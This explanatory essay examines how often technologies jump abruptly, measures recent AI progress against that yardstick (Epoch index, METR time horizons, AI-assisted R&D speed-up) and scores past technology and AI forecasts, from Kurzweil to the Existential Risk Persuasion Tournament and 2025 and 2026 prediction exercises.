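The researchers went looking for abrupt cases, so the 32% is not a base rate for technology in general, and AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound. The team may also have undercounted, because it studied some trends over short periods and could have missed jumps outside them. Still, a trend that nobody suggested is probably less likely to contain a jump equal to a century of progress. After the project, Grace thought discontinuities were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

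Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also helped with AI Impacts' research, tried to avoid the problem by starting from a Wikipedia list of technologies that was not compiled with jumps in mind. He looked at fifty and decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of them "big", or 24% of the fifty. He guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four in fifty, or roughly 10% when rounded up. For technologies that do have such a jump, he put the chance of it happening in a given year at about 1%.

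Sempere's sample is fairer, but his measurements are looser, because he relied mostly on each technology's Wikipedia entry and his own judgment. A commenter from AI Impacts compared the eight technologies that both projects had covered. Sempere had marked seven as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found large robust discontinuities in three. Three in seven is close to the one in three he had assumed. The same commenter noted that some of his categories, such as robotics, were so broad that they would probably contain a jump somewhere even if jumps were rare. Sempere checked and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones.

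For AI, Sempere raised his estimate from 10% to 30%, partly because he thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a discontinuity. He admitted that he had no principled way to make this adjustment. One reader replied that GPT-3 was almost a textbook case of continuous progress, since OpenAI had found a regular relationship between a model's size and its performance and then paid for a bigger model. The 10% estimate seems more useful, although it rests on one person's reading of fifty encyclopedia entries.

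Another commenter doubted that any of this counting mattered, since large ships may have improved gradually but still arrived suddenly for the Aztecs.

### Whether the abrupt advances were unexpected

Nobody appears to have studied systematically how much the ten events surprised experts, but the histories of the cases suggest that many did not. Ships and bridges take years to build, in full public view. The entrepreneur Cyrus Field led five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic, so the public knew what success would bring, though not when it would come. Before the 1919 flight, the Daily Mail had offered a large prize for it and several teams were competing. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but lacked the range to cross an ocean. Once they had it, the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped, reflecting all those years of improvement at once.

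Grace argues that a careful observer could have predicted the intercontinental missile's jump in the same way. The missile cut the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must start at thousands of knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Rockets were also improving more quickly than planes, so anyone following both trends could have seen that delivery time would fall sharply once rockets had enough range.

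Warm superconductors did defy expert opinion. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold, and physicists took a prize-winning 1957 theory to mean that none could work above about 30 kelvin (-243°C). In 1986 researchers found one that worked at around that limit. It was a ceramic, a kind of material nobody had expected to superconduct, but it was only 26 years ahead of the temperature trend. The 140-year jump, to over 90 kelvin, came a year later and was less surprising, because the first find had already set off a rush to test similar materials.

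Korzekwa's work comes closest to a general study of what experts believed. In nearly every major advance he looked into, experts disagreed about which methods would work until one of them did. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections, while Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection. But Korzekwa's impression is that these experts mostly agreed on the outline of the problem and knew what they didn't know. He had not checked the pattern rigorously. If it holds, a person who consulted several experts before a breakthrough would usually have heard conflicting answers. Such disagreement is only weak evidence that a breakthrough is near, because experts also disagree about ideas that never work.

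A critic in the comments argued that with enough freedom to choose the technology, the measure and the period, one can find any pattern in history. The critic preferred to look at the underlying science. In the early twentieth century, people could have used measurements of atomic masses, but not a graph of chemical explosives, to estimate how much energy a nuclear weapon might release. This is a fair criticism of using trend lines for prediction, since physicists had long discussed atomic energy, which no one could have foreseen from the trend in explosives.

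### Applying the yardstick to current AI

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests of AI models into a single scale. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had reported in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is a little over four months of progress. Some of that progress was expected in the time between the two models, so Fable 5.2 was at most about four months ahead of the trend. Lee gave Astra a lower score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Measured from that score, the jump would be about seven months of progress, which is still far less than ten years.

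A ten-year threshold is very demanding in a field that moves this fast. Meeting it would take a leap of 140 points on the Epoch index. Another common measure is the length of the tasks that an AI can complete half the time, judged by how long they take a person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for recent models this length has doubled about every three and a half months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a ten-year jump would multiply the length by ten billion, taking an AI from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person more than a million years. Even a one-year jump, which would be trivial for explosives, would take an AI from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

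One of Sempere's commenters gave an example from around 2020, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. A secret government project costing $1 trillion would have been ten thousand times as large. But it would have been less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power at the time, so AI Impacts would not have recorded it even as a moderate discontinuity.

The choice of measure matters here too. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI also gave Fable 5.2 and five other models real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. A leap on the index might be a much smaller gain in practical usefulness, just as the leap from nuclear weapons was much smaller when measured by cost. An ordinary step on the index might also make a model good enough to hire.

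Progress can also speed up without any jump. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

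A sudden jump is hard to tell from the start of a faster trend while it is happening. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which represented about six months' progress in two months on the company's index, by a rough reading of the graph in *Over eight months of progress in two*. Nine days later the company announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. At that point Mythos Preview could have been a single outlier or the start of faster progress. METR's estimate, made with seven more months of history, supports faster progress.

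AI Impacts' method largely leaves out such changes of pace. If two points in a row are far ahead, the researchers usually draw a new, steeper trend, so later points no longer count as early. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year until about the time of the first jet-propelled cars, and by 164 each year after that, but no single jump was worth more than ten years of progress on the overall trend. Grace noticed that sharp changes in pace and discontinuities often occur together, as they did in 14 of the 15 trends where the pace changed sharply, but one can happen without the other.

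AI that helps to build better AI could therefore change the world quickly without a discontinuity, since each model might be only a modest improvement on the last. At 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic would gain 0.9 years on its earlier trend every year, so it would take about eleven years to get ten years ahead.

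## Forecasts scored against what happened

To find out what experts expected of a technology, someone has to record their forecasts beforehand and later score all of them, including the unremarkable ones that came true. The organiser of a forecasting tournament sets the questions in advance, so nobody can drop a forecast because of how it turned out.

When a forecast is given as a probability, we can also measure how wrong it was. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happened, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.81.

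Over short periods, groups of forecasters do fairly well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were consistently biased on some highly consequential subjects. They covered periods ranging from hours to years, while most predictions about AGI have covered decades.

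### Old forecasts about technology

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, so that the grantmaker he worked for, Open Philanthropy, would know how far to rely on them. He found it hard to learn much of value because many old forecasts were too vague to judge, and the facts needed to check a precise one could be hard to find. Most arguments he had seen about whether such forecasting works relied on anecdotes.

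In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. A panel later judged all of them, and Richard Albright reported the results in 2002. Fewer than half had come true on time, but about 80% of those in computers and communications had.

A hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how bold the forecasts were. HN Predictions' *What Hacker News said would happen, and what actually did* (2026) grades 5,807 predictions made since 2008 on Hacker News, a technology forum. Of these, 41% came true cleanly. One was a prediction on 12 November 2026 that Anthropic would probably go public that month, which it did a week later. That prediction adds as much to the hit rate as a correct forecast made ten years ahead.

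### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for particular years in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong had nine volunteers grade 172 of the predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil's own reviews had credited him with 102 correct out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another.

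Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. The volunteers chose "false" about half the time and "true" or "weakly true" only about a quarter of the time. Only five statements got the same rating from everyone who graded them, and all five were rated false. Most of these concerned virtual reality, including a prediction that phone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images into people's eyes.

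Kurzweil mostly expected things too soon, but he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. One reader thought his software forecasts held up much better than his forecasts about hardware and biology. Speech recognition and translation apps good enough for ordinary conversation arrived only shortly before 2019, and the reader doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 just by extending the trends in those fields.

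The exact percentages depend on how the assessors divided the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil received half the available credit even though nobody had built intelligent roads.

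### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a much more careful test from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good arguments.

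By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table, based on figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| AI result | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
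|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI in all four forecasts, and the superforecasters were further off. The median expert expected Olympiad gold in 2030, about five years too late, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035, about ten years too late.

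If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones, because rapid improvement in large language models drove all of them, and anyone who underestimated that trend was bound to be wrong four times.

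Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did better on AI, where they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but the same expectation made them less accurate on climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 320,000, and the true figure was about 10,000. The AI experts may have understood their field better than the superforecasters did, or specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in whatever they study and the AI experts happened to be right.

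Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the medians still didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

The tournament also asked about AGI, but most of those forecasts can't be scored yet. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that superforecasters expected "advanced AI" by 2060 and experts by 2046. To qualify, a single system had to pass for human in a two-hour interrogation, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and quickly learn a difficult video game. Only nine of the people who gave a date were AI specialists, and their dates grew further apart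 during the tournament while the superforecasters' dates converged.

Some long-range forecasts contradicted each other. In a survey after the tournament, AI experts gave a 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 5% chance that this would happen by 2100, even though the later deadline includes the earlier one. Accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, so it didn't help identify whose long-term views to trust.

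### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences several times. It asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than AGI. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues polled 2,778 researchers. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys.

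A 13-year shift in one year suggests that many researchers had not expected the recent progress. Their forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was about one year. The wording of the question affected the answers more than the year's events did. Researchers who were asked when all occupations could be fully automated gave 2116, almost seventy years later than those asked about all tasks, even though an occupation is made up of tasks.

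Some forecasts for the earlier milestones were too pessimistic and others too optimistic. In a 2016 survey, the median researcher thought AI was about 34 years from matching the best contestants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. AI systems were beating the top human scores by the end of 2025. Researchers in the same survey expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker in under six years, but in 2022 robots were still far slower than people.

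Only about 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey responded, and people with strong views about AGI may be more willing to answer questions about it. That could push the median in either direction. This matters less when comparing one survey with the next, if the same sort of people reply each time.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In late 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to make forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of the 421 people who took part. Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, so the group already believed in fast progress.

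| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
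| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results much more accurately than the tournament's participants had, though only one year ahead. They overestimated how well AI would do at fixing software and underestimated how well it would do at hacking. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on the research benchmarks than those who expected it later, so these scores can't show which group is right about when it will arrive.

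The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because of an outdated starting figure, but also because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year when many respondents assumed it would double or triple. Forecasters could also give ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer. For revenue, 58% of these ranges did, compared with between 70% and 87% for the five benchmarks. The benchmark ranges were reasonably well calibrated, though five results in one year are a small test.

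Most of the best-known predictions for 2025 were far too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that it would be writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce. The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's older claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The only hit was the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The site seeks out the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate applies to those and not to experts in general. The nuclear stories are also a selective sample, but the selection here favours people who were too optimistic.

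Selection can make forecasters look good too. In *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI Impacts' study of sudden progress, described how he expected the years up to 2026 to go. Nardo (2026) checked each claim in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and found that the technical predictions had held up, including chatbots that turned into agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but that most of the political and cultural ones had not. But people still read this forecast because so much of it came true, and no one has scored all the similar essays written in 2021.

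The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The institute has not published a full scoring of the panel's forecasts, but some early results are available. A survey that opened on 20 April 2026 asked about METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The measure then stood at 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the progress the experts expected in eight months appeared in less than three weeks.

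The panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A mathematician working with Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The panel was right to think this more likely than not, but it allowed fifteen years for something that took about one. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median date of December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so the Riemann proof doesn't resolve it.

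A trend line did better on one question about forecasting itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in AI models' Brier scores and projected that the models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they probably have. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models have only matched a two-year-old result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

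### Late dates or no warning

Experts had warned of most of the AI results that came early, but their dates were too late. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts thought Olympiad gold was likely within about eight years and gave it roughly a one in twelve chance of coming by mid-2025, which is very different from calling it moonshine. The superforecasters' 2.3% is harder to defend as a warning. It is well below the ten percent that Fermi called remote, and a person planning three years ahead would probably have ignored it.

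Scored forecasts can't reveal every kind of surprise, because someone has to think of a question before anyone can answer it. Organizers of a forecasting tournament in 1933 could have asked when atomic energy would become usable, but not about fission. If AI produces something that nobody has imagined, no forecaster will lose points for missing it. These records therefore probably make experts look somewhat better at warning us than they are.

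Correcting the AGI dates for past forecasting errors gives different results depending on which forecast is used. The experts expected Olympiad gold in about eight years, and it took less than three. If their 24-year wait for advanced AI shrank in the same proportion, advanced AI would arrive in about 2031 instead of 2046. The same correction moves the superforecasters' date from 2060 to about 2031. But the Olympiad was the biggest surprise of the four AI results, and a correction based on the laundry forecast would move the dates later.
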